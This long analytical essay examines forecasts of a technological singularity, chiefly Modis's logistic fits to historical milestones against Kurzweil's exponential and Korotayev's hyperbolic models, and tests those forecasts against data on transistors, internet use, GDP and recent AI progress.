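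The end dates are less certain than their closeness to each other suggests. Older milestones barely constrain them, because moving an end date by a few decades hardly changes the time between it and an event 100,000 years ago. For Panov's last transition, in 1950, Korotayev needed the date of the next one and used the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. That 41-year interval alone gives an end date of 1950 + 1.886 × 41, or 2027. If he had used artificial intelligence in 2023 instead, the same calculation would give 2088. Panov's own method, applied to much the same list, gave 2004.

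### Why Korotayev expects a turning point

Read literally, Korotayev's formulas predict infinitely frequent milestones before the end of the decade. He rejects that reading because a very similar formula for world population stopped matching the data. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in "Doomsday", an article in *Science*, that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. In the rounded version that Korotayev uses, population in millions is 215,000 / (2027 − t). This gives 3.8 billion for 1970, which is close to the true figure. For 2020 it gives 31 billion, but the actual population was below 8 billion.

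Population growth stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the predicted explosion, and has since looked more and more like a logistic curve. Korotayev concludes that such an end date marks roughly when an old pattern of growth has to give way to a new one. He believes that the acceleration of milestones also ended a few decades before 2027, and cites studies of slowing technological and economic growth.

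Nobody compiled the population figures by choosing memorable events, so the hyperbola they followed until about 1970 is evidence that at least one kind of acceleration was real. Korotayev explains the acceleration by a feedback in which a more complex system needs less time for its next step. In his formula, doubling the frequency of milestones quadruples the speed at which that frequency rises. He also argues that the equations for population and for milestones can each be derived from the other, but he attributes the closeness of their dates, 2027 and 2029, largely to coincidence.

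His conclusion about the milestones still depends on the analogy with population. An infinite frequency is impossible, so the hyperbola must fail before its end date, but the formula doesn't show how early it fails or what replaces it. The frequency could fall or stay constant at a high level. The fitted milestones also contain no break in the 1970s. The last interval on Modis's list, from 1950 to 1995, is 45 years, only slightly longer than the 38 years that the hyperbola gives.

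Other writers have taken the end date more seriously. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) expects a "crucial global polyfurcation", a point at which history could branch in several directions, around the middle of the century. He bases this on calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers. Korotayev objects that Panov, the Russian, calculated a date of 2004, and that neither Kurzweil nor the Australian economist Graeme Snooks calculated a mathematical end date.

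### Coren's thirteen transitions

Modis also fitted his logistic to Richard Coren's thirteen transitions and found a midpoint around 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with his own midpoint of 1990, considering how few points Coren had. He admitted that the agreement had to be fortuitous, given the errors he had not accounted for, but still thought it provided some corroboration.

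Coren, an engineer at Drexel University, had reached a very different result from the same events. He explained his method in *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001), where he numbered the events from 0, for the Big Bang, to 12, for digital computing, and plotted the logarithm of their ages. The first eleven, up to the invention of writing, fell near a straight line on which each event is 4.6 times as old as the next. Printing and computing were too recent to fit. On the line, they would be about 770 and 170 years old, but in 2000 they were only 545 and 55.

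Coren solved this by counting back from 2135 instead of the actual present, which makes printing 680 years old and computing 190 and puts both close to the line. The series then converges in 2135, and he expected the next transition in about a hundred years. Modis's version of the list uses 2140. Two recent events therefore determine Coren's end date, since he chose it to make them fit. He also wrote that his theory had "directed event selection", so the straightness of the line is not independent evidence for the theory.

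The adjusted year matters much less for Modis's fit, which uses the intervals between events. Printing and computing are 500 years apart, whichever year one counts from. But this is the last interval on the list, so the last measured complexity change belongs to printing, the twelfth event in Modis's numbering. His fitted midpoint is at 12.83, beyond all the data. He had to date it by going 83 percent of the way from printing in 1445 to computing in 1945.

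Coren's dates show no sign of a slowdown before that. The complexity change rises by a factor of 6.6 from writing to printing, compared with an average factor of 4.7 per step over the whole list. When a fit places the peak immediately after an unusually large rise, the peak comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The same thirteen events are compatible with a slowdown since 1860 or an acceleration until 2135. They support Modis's general finding that intervals have shrunk, but give little support to his claim that the shrinking is over.

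### S-curves within S-curves

A long acceleration can also consist of many episodes that each slow down. Kurzweil's law relies on this idea for successive technologies, and Modis extended it to the whole history of complexity by drawing seven small S-curves through his milestones.

| Phase | Main period of acceleration (years ago) | Event near the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic | 13.1 billion to 7.9 billion | Star formation |
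| Geological | 1.45 billion to 820 million | Multicellular life |
| Hominization | 19.5 million to 625,000 | Walking upright, stone tools |
| Homo sapiens | 434,000 to 239,000 | Domestication of fire |
| Modern human | 107,000 to 15,100 | Rock art |
| Civilization | 10,700 to 5,000 | Writing, the wheel |
| Scientific | 539 to 100 | Steam engine |

Each period runs from 10 to 90 percent of its small curve. Modis's large S-curve describes accumulated complexity, while the small ones describe the change in complexity per milestone. Milestones keep arriving at a steady rate after a small curve flattens, so Modis did not regard the Cambrian explosion as a special turning point. It falls in the gap of about 800 million years between the second and third phases, when, in his view, important events came at a high but roughly constant rate.

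Modis offered these curves only as guides for the eye. A proper fit would mean little, because seven S-curves with three parameters each would have 21 parameters for 27 data points and could follow almost any sequence. The lengths of the phases also follow no regular pattern. The third is about 97 times as long as the fourth, which is only about twice as long as the fifth.

The physicist David LePoire proposed a more regular scheme in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*. He divides history since the formation of the Earth into three stages, which began 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each has its own means of storing information: genes, then brains, then writing. Each stage contains six transitions, each about three times as fast as the one before, so a whole stage is a thousand times as fast as the previous one.

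LePoire gives a physical mechanism for the steps, which Modis's seven phases lack. A system that receives a steady supply of energy can reorganise itself when the flow passes a critical level, and the new organisation can then handle more energy. On his list, early cells begin to capture sunlight, primates find richer food that supports larger brains, fire makes food yield more energy, and industry burns fossil fuels. In *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History*, LePoire describes each of the three stages as its own logistic curve, with fast expansion into a new niche followed by slower integration.

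Every transition on LePoire's list begins 5 or 15 times a power of ten years ago, from 150 million years for mammals, 50 million for primates and 15 million for hominids down to 50 years for the information age. He spaced the transitions by a factor of about three from the start, so their even spacing cannot confirm that factor. The list is reasonable as a possible way to organise the changes, which is how he offers it. His best evidence for nested curves comes from a single field, fundamental physics, where he found logistic growth in the subfields as well as in the whole. He says nobody knows why a large transition should divide into six or seven smaller ones.

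LePoire also wrote down an equation for growth that accelerates like a hyperbola and later levels off. If y is the share of the final complexity reached so far, his three rules for its growth per year are:

- accelerating returns: y′ = ky²
- logistic: y′ = ky(1 − y)
- combined: y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

When y is small, the combined rule gives nearly the same growth as pure accelerating returns. It gives 81 percent as much at a tenth of the ceiling and 25 percent as much at half the ceiling.

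The combined rule is Modis's logistic rewritten in calendar time. In Modis's model, complexity grows per milestone in proportion to y(1 − y). Under the equal-importance assumption, the number of milestones per year is proportional to that growth. Multiplying growth per milestone by milestones per year therefore gives [y(1 − y)]². Modis's exponential, with growth per milestone proportional to y, likewise becomes y², which is the rule for accelerating returns. LePoire and Modis were therefore comparing the same two curves on different axes, although this derivation treats the milestones as a continuous flow.

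LePoire leans towards a slowdown but doesn't claim that the milestones establish one. He suggests that if the turning point was in 2000, the twenty-first century might bring change about as fast as the twentieth did, with no further acceleration. In *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* (2023), he still asks whether the pace will keep rising or will slow down, as most earlier waves of technology did when they matured.

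Modis cites as further support a journal article in which Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked how many singularities are near. They studied profound social changes over shorter periods than he did, and he says their work corroborates a decline in complexity "sometime in the future". That wording fits a peak a century from now as well as it fits one around 1990 or 2015.

### Which curves the milestones can tell apart

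The next table compares the hyperbola Korotayev fitted to Modis's list with the logistic curve Modis published in 2002. The values for both curves are calculated from their formulas.

| No. | Milestone | Actual years to the next | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First complex cells | 1 billion | 970 million | 1 billion |
| 9 | Asteroid collision, first primates | 26 million | 27 million | 21 million |
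| 12 | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 2.9 million | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 715 | 432 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 38 | 42 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | unknown in 2002 | 17 | 38 |
| 29 | Next milestone | unknown in 2002 | 8 | 45 |

Both curves roughly fit the milestones over two billion years, and neither is consistently better. The hyperbola is closer for the fall of Rome and the logistic for the transistor, but margins of this size are ordinary for this list. If the lists reflect history and not just the way people remember it, the milestones rule out a constant pace and an exponential in calendar time. They don't rule out a hyperbola that bends in the 1970s, as Korotayev supposes, or around 1990, as Modis does, or one that had not yet bent when the lists were made.

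The hyperbola and the logistic differ clearly only for milestones after the internet. Counting from 1995, the hyperbola puts the next two milestones around 2012 and 2020, while the logistic has none before 2033.

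## How Kurzweil and Vinge replied

Springer printed short replies from Kurzweil and Vinge at the end of Modis's 2012 chapter. Several curves fit the milestones up to 2000 about equally well, so both men could have attacked Modis's fits, but neither did. Kurzweil didn't mention the milestones, although Modis had called the chart of them the platform for Kurzweil's whole argument. He accused Modis of attacking a straw man and based his own case on the falling price of computing. Vinge found the chapter's "cosmic reach" interesting, then discussed what it would take to build a superhuman intelligence.

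### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil replied that his law already allows for the S-curve of each technology. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. Transistors then replaced them, followed by integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. He argued that the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, had grown exponentially through all these changes for well over a century, and that the growth rate was also rising.

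By this standard, most of Modis's evidence was irrelevant, because population, gross domestic product (GDP), road deaths, AIDS and nuclear power are not information technologies. The number of internet users has to level off when everyone is online, so Kurzweil would measure bits per dollar instead. He also rejected the number of transistors on a chip as a measure, because it describes only one technology in the chain.

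Kurzweil had stated his law more broadly in 2005. Rieber and a co-author, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote him as writing in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Elsewhere in the book he counted the rate of adoption as one of those aspects, and the number of internet users is a measure of adoption. Modis pointed out that the book also has charts of US GDP and the internet's growth. Modis's examples were therefore a fair response to the book, though they are weak evidence against the narrower law that Kurzweil defended in 2012.

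That narrower law is enough for Kurzweil's forecast of 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation, which does not use the milestones. He estimated that a thousand dollars would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, multiplied this by the world's yearly spending on computers, and compared the result with an estimate of what human brains can do.

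Kurzweil also explained why the growth might speed up. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* treats computing power per dollar and the world's knowledge of how to build computers as driving each other. If each grows in proportion to the other, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate increases, which Kurzweil calls doubly exponential growth.

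Modis objected in 2006 that this pattern appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price, and that dividing one S-curve by another needn't give a double exponential. Suppose a chip's performance rises by 40 percent a year while its price stays the same, and then the price starts to fall by 20 percent a year. Performance per dollar grows by 40 percent a year at first and then by 75 percent. Once performance levels off, that growth drops to 25 percent. Growth therefore speeds up shortly before it slows down, and Modis is right that such a pattern can't simply be extrapolated. But performance per dollar would keep growing until the price also stopped falling.

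Kurzweil updated the figures in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He estimates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months, and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. Together, these estimates imply a doubling about every 20 months between 1959 and 2005, so by his numbers the growth did speed up. But his chart uses the best machine available at each date and treats an operation in 1959 as equivalent to one in 2023. Part of the recent gain comes from specialised chips that do simpler arithmetic than a general-purpose computer.

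The new book also gives the milestones a smaller role. The 2005 book had its milestone charts in the first chapter. The introduction and first chapter of the 2024 book have only one chart, of computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil calls this the most important trend behind technological civilisation. The second chapter describes the older history in words. He writes that 2.9 billion years passed between the first life and the first multicellular life, another 500 million before animals walked on land, and 200 million more before the first mammals.

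His dates for the evolution of the brain do not show the same steady acceleration. It took over 100 million years to get from simple nerve nets to a centralised brain, 350 to 400 million more to the first neocortex (the part of the brain most involved in higher thought), and then about 200 million to the modern human brain.

In 2012 Kurzweil also answered Modis's claim that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation. He replied that his book spent about a hundred pages on software, and he quoted an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This was only one kind of problem, and a favourable one for algorithms,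 but it shows why a slowdown in hardware wouldn't necessarily end progress in what computers can do.

### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

Modis's main answer to the idea of successive technologies was that their small S-curves add up to a larger one, which also flattens eventually. He suggested that Kurzweil was unaware of this. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant, but he does accept a final limit, set by the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information. He puts it trillions of times above the 2012 level. At one doubling every 16 months, a trillionfold gain takes 53 years, so computing would not reach this limit until about 2065. Both men therefore accept a limit but disagree about how high it is.

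Modis gives two historical examples of a large S-curve made up of smaller ones. The discovery of the stable chemical elements took three centuries and went through four phases of growth, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both larger curves flattened for obvious reasons, because there are only so many stable elements and Italy needs only so many railways. Researchers also drew these curves when most of the growth was over. The examples show that a chain of S-curves can form a larger one, though Modis wrote only that it "may" do so. But they give no method for recognising the larger curve's ceiling before growth reaches it.

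Modis took the example of the chemical elements from Derek de Solla Price, a historian who studied the growth of science. The foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an expanded edition of Price's book, stresses that science grows logistically and must eventually saturate. But Price didn't think a ceiling always ends growth. Ekers (2009) reports in *Big and Small* that Price listed three possible outcomes: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a change of technology or organisation starts a new period of exponential growth.

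Particle accelerators are a good test because they repeatedly had the third outcome. Ekers describes how each type of accelerator reached a ceiling and another type replaced it, so that beam energy grew exponentially, rising ten-billion-fold in 60 years. *High Energy Colliders* gives a slightly lower rate, 33-fold per decade for six decades, and projected that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would continue the trend in 2005.

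The trend did not continue. *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014) reported that progress had slowed considerably, and *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (2022) noted a slowdown in the highest energies over the past couple of decades. The trend is measured by the energy a beam would need to produce equally violent collisions with a stationary target, which rises with the square of the actual collision energy. Two more decades of 33-fold growth per decade would therefore have required a machine with about 33 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider by 2025, and no such machine exists.

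This supports Modis's view that a chain of technologies eventually runs out. It also shows that the individual S-curves are little help in predicting when that will happen. For sixty years, one type of accelerator after another levelled off while the overall trend continued.

Kurzweil's choice of computing also raises a problem of selection. Ekers suggests, as a simplified conclusion from Price, that fields die when they stop growing exponentially, so all the active ones are still growing exponentially. If so, anyone who looks for long exponentials among today's leading technologies is bound to find some, and their past growth is weaker evidence of future growth than it seems.

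#### Life cycles and Windows

Modis did have a method for locating the larger curve. In *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994), he split a logistic curve into smaller ones and applied the idea to the computer sales of Digital Equipment Corporation, where he had worked. The small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. A table in his 2012 chapter converts the length of a product's life into a position on the large curve.

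| Length of life cycle (longest = 1) | Position before the midpoint (% of ceiling) | Position after the midpoint (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 31.4 | 68.6 |
| 0.41 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.30 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
| 0.17 | 3.1 | 96.9 |

Modis imagines a worker on a loading dock who notices that the names on computer boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker can conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. But this assumes that the longest product life the worker remembers marks the middle of the process.

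Modis made the same assumption about Microsoft Windows. The longest wait for a new version had come after Windows XP, so he put XP at the midpoint. The waits after Vista and Windows 7 were a little over half as long, which placed Windows between 69 and 80 percent of the way to its ceiling. He expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But more than six years then passed between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021, compared with five between XP and Vista. The wait after XP was therefore not the longest, and the estimate based on it fails.

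The method also conflicts with how he read the milestones. He took shrinking intervals to mean that growth was past its midpoint in the case of Windows, but that the midpoint was still ahead in the case of cosmic history. He could defend the difference by saying that the small curves vary in size, while he assumes that the milestones are equally important. But without that assumption, the same shrinking intervals could mean that change is almost over or has barely begun.

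#### When a new curve begins

Two of Modis's other examples have since risen above the curves he fitted to them. For the first, US oil, his S-curve for total production to date fitted the data closely and implied that yearly output would keep declining. Output instead rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 13.2 million in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, after companies learned to extract oil from shale.

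The second is Microsoft's revenue. Modis (2007) fitted one S-curve to the revenue and another to its running total, and got "dramatically different" forecasts. He preferred the one based on the running total and thought the company's niche might be half full, which would have put revenue close to its peak. Microsoft reported $51 billion for its 2007 financial year and $282 billion for 2025, more than three times as much after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became "a different species", and its move into cloud computing might qualify. But in that case the exception is just what one would expect from Kurzweil's argument that new technologies take over from old ones.

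In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a 2011 summary of his case, Modis argued that growth slows between successive S-curves, when "things" regroup. That happens if the new technology starts late, but there may be no pause if it starts while the old one is still growing. Modis expected a lull of about 20 years in microchips and operating systems, ending around 2030, and a decade of slow growth for the internet.

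### How much growth is left after the "knee"

Kurzweil often describes exponential growth as having a "knee", a stage at which it becomes explosive, and in 2005 he thought that many technologies were approaching theirs. Modis showed that an exponential has no such point, because it always grows at the same percentage rate. The knee is just where the line seems to turn upwards on a particular graph, and stretching the vertical axis moves it. When Modis did this with a single curve, the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil repeats the mistake in his 2024 book, where he says that the world entered the steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s.

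Modis showed that the knee depends on the observer, then used it to measure how much growth remained. He redefined it as the moment when growth starts to seriously affect society, and looked at how far three processes had progressed by that point.

| Process | Where Modis put the knee | Share of the ceiling | Growth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (2006) | 1950 | 28% | 3.6-fold |
| World population (2006, alternative) | Mid-17th century | 8% | 13-fold |
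| US oil (2006) | Early growth | 10% | 10-fold |
| US oil (2012) | Early 1930s | 7% | 14-fold |
| Transistors per chip (2006) | The present | 3% | 32-fold |
| Transistors per chip (2012) | The present | 12.5% | 8-fold |

In 2006 Modis concluded that the knee, where growth starts to look explosive, comes at 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling, and by 2012 he had narrowed this to 7 to 13 percent. So anything that already looked explosive, including computing, could grow to at most about 14 times its current level, which he considered far too little to cause a singularity.

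He also offered a theoretical range of 10 to 13 percent. The upper figure is where he thinks people would notice that an S-curve has diverged from an exponential. He bases the lower figure on an analogy with infant mortality, reasoning that a rabbit can still eat a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height, and that growth this early can't have much impact. But two of his examples, oil and population, have knees below 10 percent. A process with a very high ceiling can also have an enormous impact long before it reaches a tenth of that ceiling.

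Modis's population results depend heavily on his choices. The knee moves by three centuries between his two versions, and both assume a ceiling of 9 billion people. If he had used the 1.75 trillion from his other fit, the 1950 population of 2.5 billion could still have grown 700-fold before reaching the ceiling.

For transistors, the argument is circular. Modis located the knee by dividing the present number by an assumed future maximum, so the resulting percentage can't be evidence for that maximum. In 2006, he used Gordon Moore's remark that chips had five more generations of improvement ahead, which allows at most 32-fold growth and puts the knee at 3 percent of the maximum. By 2012, Moore expected only three more generations, which lowered the growth limit to eightfold and raised the knee to 12.5 percent.

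In his 2006 review, Modis said that any trend with a knee could grow less than 100-fold beyond it, even with a generous allowance for error. If the knee was around 2005, as Kurzweil's book suggested, computing per dollar should have grown less than 100-fold since then. Kurzweil estimates that it had grown 11,200-fold by 2023.

When Modis himself calculated a limit for supercomputers, he placed the knee in 2045 and got a maximum of about 10^25 operations per second, compared with Kurzweil's 10^50. Moving the knee by forty years allows all the growth in between, so no one can use the rule to predict when growth will stop without first settling where the knee is.

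### Transistors, internet users and GDP since 2012

In his 2012 chapter, Modis made three forecasts that later data can test. He offered them as evidence that the trends behind the singularity were already levelling off.

Transistor counts have exceeded the eightfold limit. Modis cited Intel's Poulson chip, which has 3.1 billion transistors, as a sign of the slowdown. Apple gives a count of 184 billion for its M3 Ultra, released in 2025, which is 59 times as many. The M3 Ultra joins two pieces of silicon, but each alone has about 30 times as many transistors as Poulson.

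Comparing a server processor with another company's chip may exaggerate the growth, so graphics chips are a stricter test. Nvidia's largest graphics chip in 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and each of the two pieces in its 2024 Blackwell chip has 104 billion. This 15-fold increase amounts to a doubling about every three years. Growth in the largest graphics chips has slowed from the two-year doubling of Moore's law, but by much less than Modis expected.

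Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of people to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. He thought any further rise would have to wait for roads, schools and better living standards. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world, were online in 2025. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, so were about 70 percent of people elsewhere. The worldwide share was about 40 percent in 2015, so the decade of slow growth did not occur either. His ceilings for the two rich regions, 72 percent and about 67 percent, were also too low, since more than 90 percent of people in both now use the internet.

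Kurzweil was right that adoption must saturate and is a poor test of his law. But Modis's forecast was a fair test of whether he could find a ceiling from early data, and the actual figure is already more than twice what he predicted.

**US GDP.** Modis's curve for the US economy reached its midpoint around 2013, and he predicted that growth would progressively slow after that. According to US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, growth after inflation averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 2002 to 2012 and about 2.4 percent from 2012 to 2025. In 2017 dollars, the economy added about $300 billion a year in the first period and $490 billion in the second. The dollar comparison is the better test, because yearly additions on an S-curve are largest at the midpoint and shrink afterwards.

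The test isn't decisive, because the 2008 financial crisis made the first period unusually weak. An S-curve is also almost straight near its midpoint, so booms and recessions could easily hide a small decline. Growth of 2.4 percent is well below the average for the second half of the twentieth century, which supports Modis's objection to fitting a single exponential to the whole series. However, the slowdown he dated to 2013 doesn't appear in the data.

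### Superhuman intelligence without a trend

In his reply, Vinge repeated that the singularity is the rise of superhuman intelligence. He wrote that the critical question is how much computation and what software are enough to produce it, and whether progress will get that far. He saw good progress in almost every line of research. Barring catastrophes such as nuclear war, he thought a future without a singularity might be "the most bizarre outcome of all".

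On this view, computing could pass the midpoint of a logistic curve and still produce a superhuman machine before it levels off. Modis put the growth left after the knee at a factor of roughly 7 to 14. Even that range would rule out such a machine only if building it required more growth, and he never estimated how much it would require.

Modis did give some reasons to doubt that such machines would take over. He expected people to lose interest in ever faster computers, just as they stopped demanding thinner pocket calculators. He also argued that human intelligence includes the body's ability to heal, grow and reproduce, which nobody understands well. He thought machines would need bodies to study this ability, but couldn't build those bodies without already understanding it.

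The last argument is weak, because people could build the first bodies, and scientists routinely study things they don't yet understand. A machine also doesn't need to heal or reproduce like a human to be better at science or engineering. Modis's point that fast thinking alone does not bring power is stronger, but it concerns what a superhuman machine could do, while Vinge claimed that one would exist.

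The mathematician I. J. Good had already made an argument in 1965 that doesn't depend on any historical trend. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

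Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, separated this idea from Kurzweil's in a 2007 essay on three schools of thought about the singularity. According to the first, to which he assigned Kurzweil, change accelerates predictably. According to the second, associated with Vinge, the future becomes unpredictable once there are minds smarter than human ones. According to the third, which follows Good, a feedback loop will begin once technology can improve intelligence. Yudkowsky warned against mixing the three, because someone can accept one and reject the others.

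In the LessWrong discussion *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, one commenter said Kurzweil's writings were one of the main reasons they had long dismissed the singularity, until they saw the idea presented more sensibly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in more detail in a 2010 journal article. He argued that if people create a machine as intelligent as themselves by a method they can keep improving, they can then create a more intelligent one, and that machine can take over the improving. Chalmers allowed that disasters, limited resources or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent this. He also doubted forecasts based on hardware, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right software, and he accepted that the process might take centuries. A peak in the frequency of milestones around 1990 would not affect his argument.

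Yet to predict an explosion from the feedback loop, one must also assume that improvements don't become too hard to find. If every redesign makes a machine 50 percent better, ten redesigns make it 58 times as good as the original. But if the first redesign makes it 50 percent better and each later one brings only half the percentage gain of the one before, the machine never becomes more than about 2.4 times as good, however often it redesigns itself.

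Good's argument therefore leaves a singularity possible despite Modis's data, but it lacks the dated forecast that made Kurzweil's version so striking. It also can't use thirteen billion years of shortening intervals as support. History is still relevant to it, though. If milestones were becoming rarer because each discovery took more work than the last, that would be a reason to expect a self-improving machine to run into the same difficulty. Modis's measure can't show whether this is happening, because it counts the years between milestones but not the people working to produce them.

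## The forecasts compared with events since 2000

Modis's two curves gave very different dates for the milestone after the internet. The next table shows the forecasts as Modis printed them in 2022.

| Milestone number | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The 2002 paper gives 2038, 2083 and 2152 for the first three logistic dates, because Modis was still counting from 2000 instead of 1995.

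### No milestone by 2022

In 2012 Modis wrote that there was still no obvious candidate for milestone 29, even though significant discoveries kept coming. In his article in the journal's March 2022 issue (reported in AAI Foresight's *Tech Breakthroughs and Breakdowns; No Singularity; and more*, 2022), he counted five milestones that the exponential had predicted but that had not occurred. He wrote that he had seen many small milestones but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He took this, along with the entropy argument, as support for the logistic curve.

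The exponential did badly. It predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021, and even by generous standards it is hard to name five events from those years that rank with the transistor. These misses count as one failed forecast, because the later four follow from the first. By 2022, 27 years had passed since the internet milestone, twice the predicted 13.4. Only two of the 27 earlier intervals differed from the exponential by a larger factor, so this is fairly good evidence against it, though well short of a refutation. Modis had warned in 2012 that the date on which the exponential becomes infinite could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

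The logistic fit's forecast of no milestone before 2033 has also held so far, but this is weak evidence for the fit, because any theory in which major turning points are rare would have predicted the same.

Modis also left open what milestone 29 would be. Either a Mars landing or an ecological disaster could fulfil his forecast, so he was forecasting only a date. In 2022 he added a human mission to Mars to the advances in artificial intelligence and related fields that he had suggested for 2033, and he proposed teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. As an alternative, he offered two undated future milestones from Paul Boyer's list: the devastation of other species and the environment by humans, and the disappearance of humans.

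### What could have counted

Modis decided by himself that nothing since 1995 qualified as a milestone, although there were candidates. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within about a decade smartphones had brought the internet to billions of people. In 2012 biologists showed that the CRISPR system could be used to cut DNA at a chosen place, which made gene editing cheap and precise. In the same year a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most later progress in artificial intelligence built on that method.

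The next table shows the intervals that result from adding these events to Modis's list, with artificial intelligence in 2023 as the last milestone. Modis made no such comparison.

| List or curve | Successive intervals after the internet (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 28 |
| Smartphones added (2007) | 12, 16 |
| Gene editing and deep learning added (2012) | 17, 11 |
| Both added | 12, 5, 11 |
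| Exponential | 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 17, 8 |
| Logistic | 38, 45, 69 |

The hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to Modis's dates put the next two milestones around 2012 and 2020. If there was a milestone in 2012, the two came in 2012 and 2023, and the hyperbola looks remarkably successful. Otherwise, the first came in 2023, 11 years later than forecast.

There are reasonable objections to all three additions. The smartphone combines the internet with the mobile phone, gene editing has so far treated few patients, and deep learning may belong to the same milestone as the artificial intelligence it led to. But similar objections apply to earlier milestones. The internet built on the computer, and few people had benefited from the discovery of DNA's structure by the date of that milestone. In 2002, nobody had written down what would qualify an event as a milestone.

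In the 2025 paper, Modis gave a rule for dating milestones but not for choosing them. A milestone is dated to when society began to feel its impact significantly, not to when someone first documented the discovery. The rule suits a date of 1995 for the internet, which had already existed for decades. It also suits a date of late 2023 for gene editing, when British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment, so gene editing could share a milestone with artificial intelligence.

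But Modis doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. He puts the milestone for the transistor (1947) and the description of DNA's structure (1953) around 1950, before either had much effect on daily life. If he had dated artificial intelligence the same way, 2012 would have been a natural choice.

In 2012 Modis was sceptical of the suggestion that Facebook belonged on his list, but the latest milestone on the new list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which he dates to 2023. That date fits only artificial intelligence, since Facebook had already passed a billion users in 2012.

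### Artificial intelligence as the latest milestone

Modis changed his mind about recent milestones soon after chatbots became popular. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) introduced the list of 14 human milestones and placed artificial intelligence at the start of the downward slope, with a somewhat smaller contribution to complexity than the internet's. By 2025 he had revised this to a slightly larger one.

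For the shorter list, Modis kept Sagan's and Boyer's lists and the one he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists proposed one or two additions each, and he says that they tacitly approved the rest. Sagan's and Boyer's lists predate the events of 2023, so that date has little independent support, although few people would dispute the importance of artificial intelligence.

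The curve fitted to the new list dates later milestones differently from the 2002 curve. Milestones 14–18 on the new list correspond to milestones 29–33 on the old one.

| New number | 2002 logistic | 2025 fit, all 128 events | 2025 fit, 56 major events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2033 | 2023 (already reached) | 2023 (already reached) |
| 15 | 2078 | 2052 | 2050 |
| 16 | 2146 | 2092 | 2085 |
| 17 | 2270 | 2163 | 2142 |
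| 18 | 2515 | 2310 | 2251 |

Modis describes the new results as largely compatible with those of 2002 and says that artificial intelligence seems to reinforce his old conclusion. But every forecast milestone now comes earlier. The new curve has three milestones in the twenty-first century, up from two in the 2002 curve and as many as his list has in the twentieth. His current forecast therefore implies that this century will be about as eventful as the last, with most of the slowdown coming after 2100.

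Modis also writes that his method predicted artificial intelligence by 2033 and that artificial intelligence arrived ten years early. The earlier forecast was less specific than that, since artificial intelligence was only one item in a suggested cluster.

#### What the 28-year interval implies

Modis's papers don't compare the new interval, the 28 years between the internet and artificial intelligence, with both of his 2002 curves. The logistic predicted 38 years, too long by a factor of 1.4, and the exponential predicted 13.4 years, too short by a factor of 2.1. The logistic was therefore closer, but the exponential would have been closer if Modis had dated artificial intelligence before about 2018.

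The same interval counts against the claim that change peaked around 1990. It is much shorter than the 45 years between the transistor and the internet, so complexity change rose by about 60 percent, from 0.022 to 0.036. The 2002 logistic has a maximum of 0.0266, so no interval on it can be shorter than about 37.6 years. On Modis's own measure, change therefore rose to a third above that maximum.

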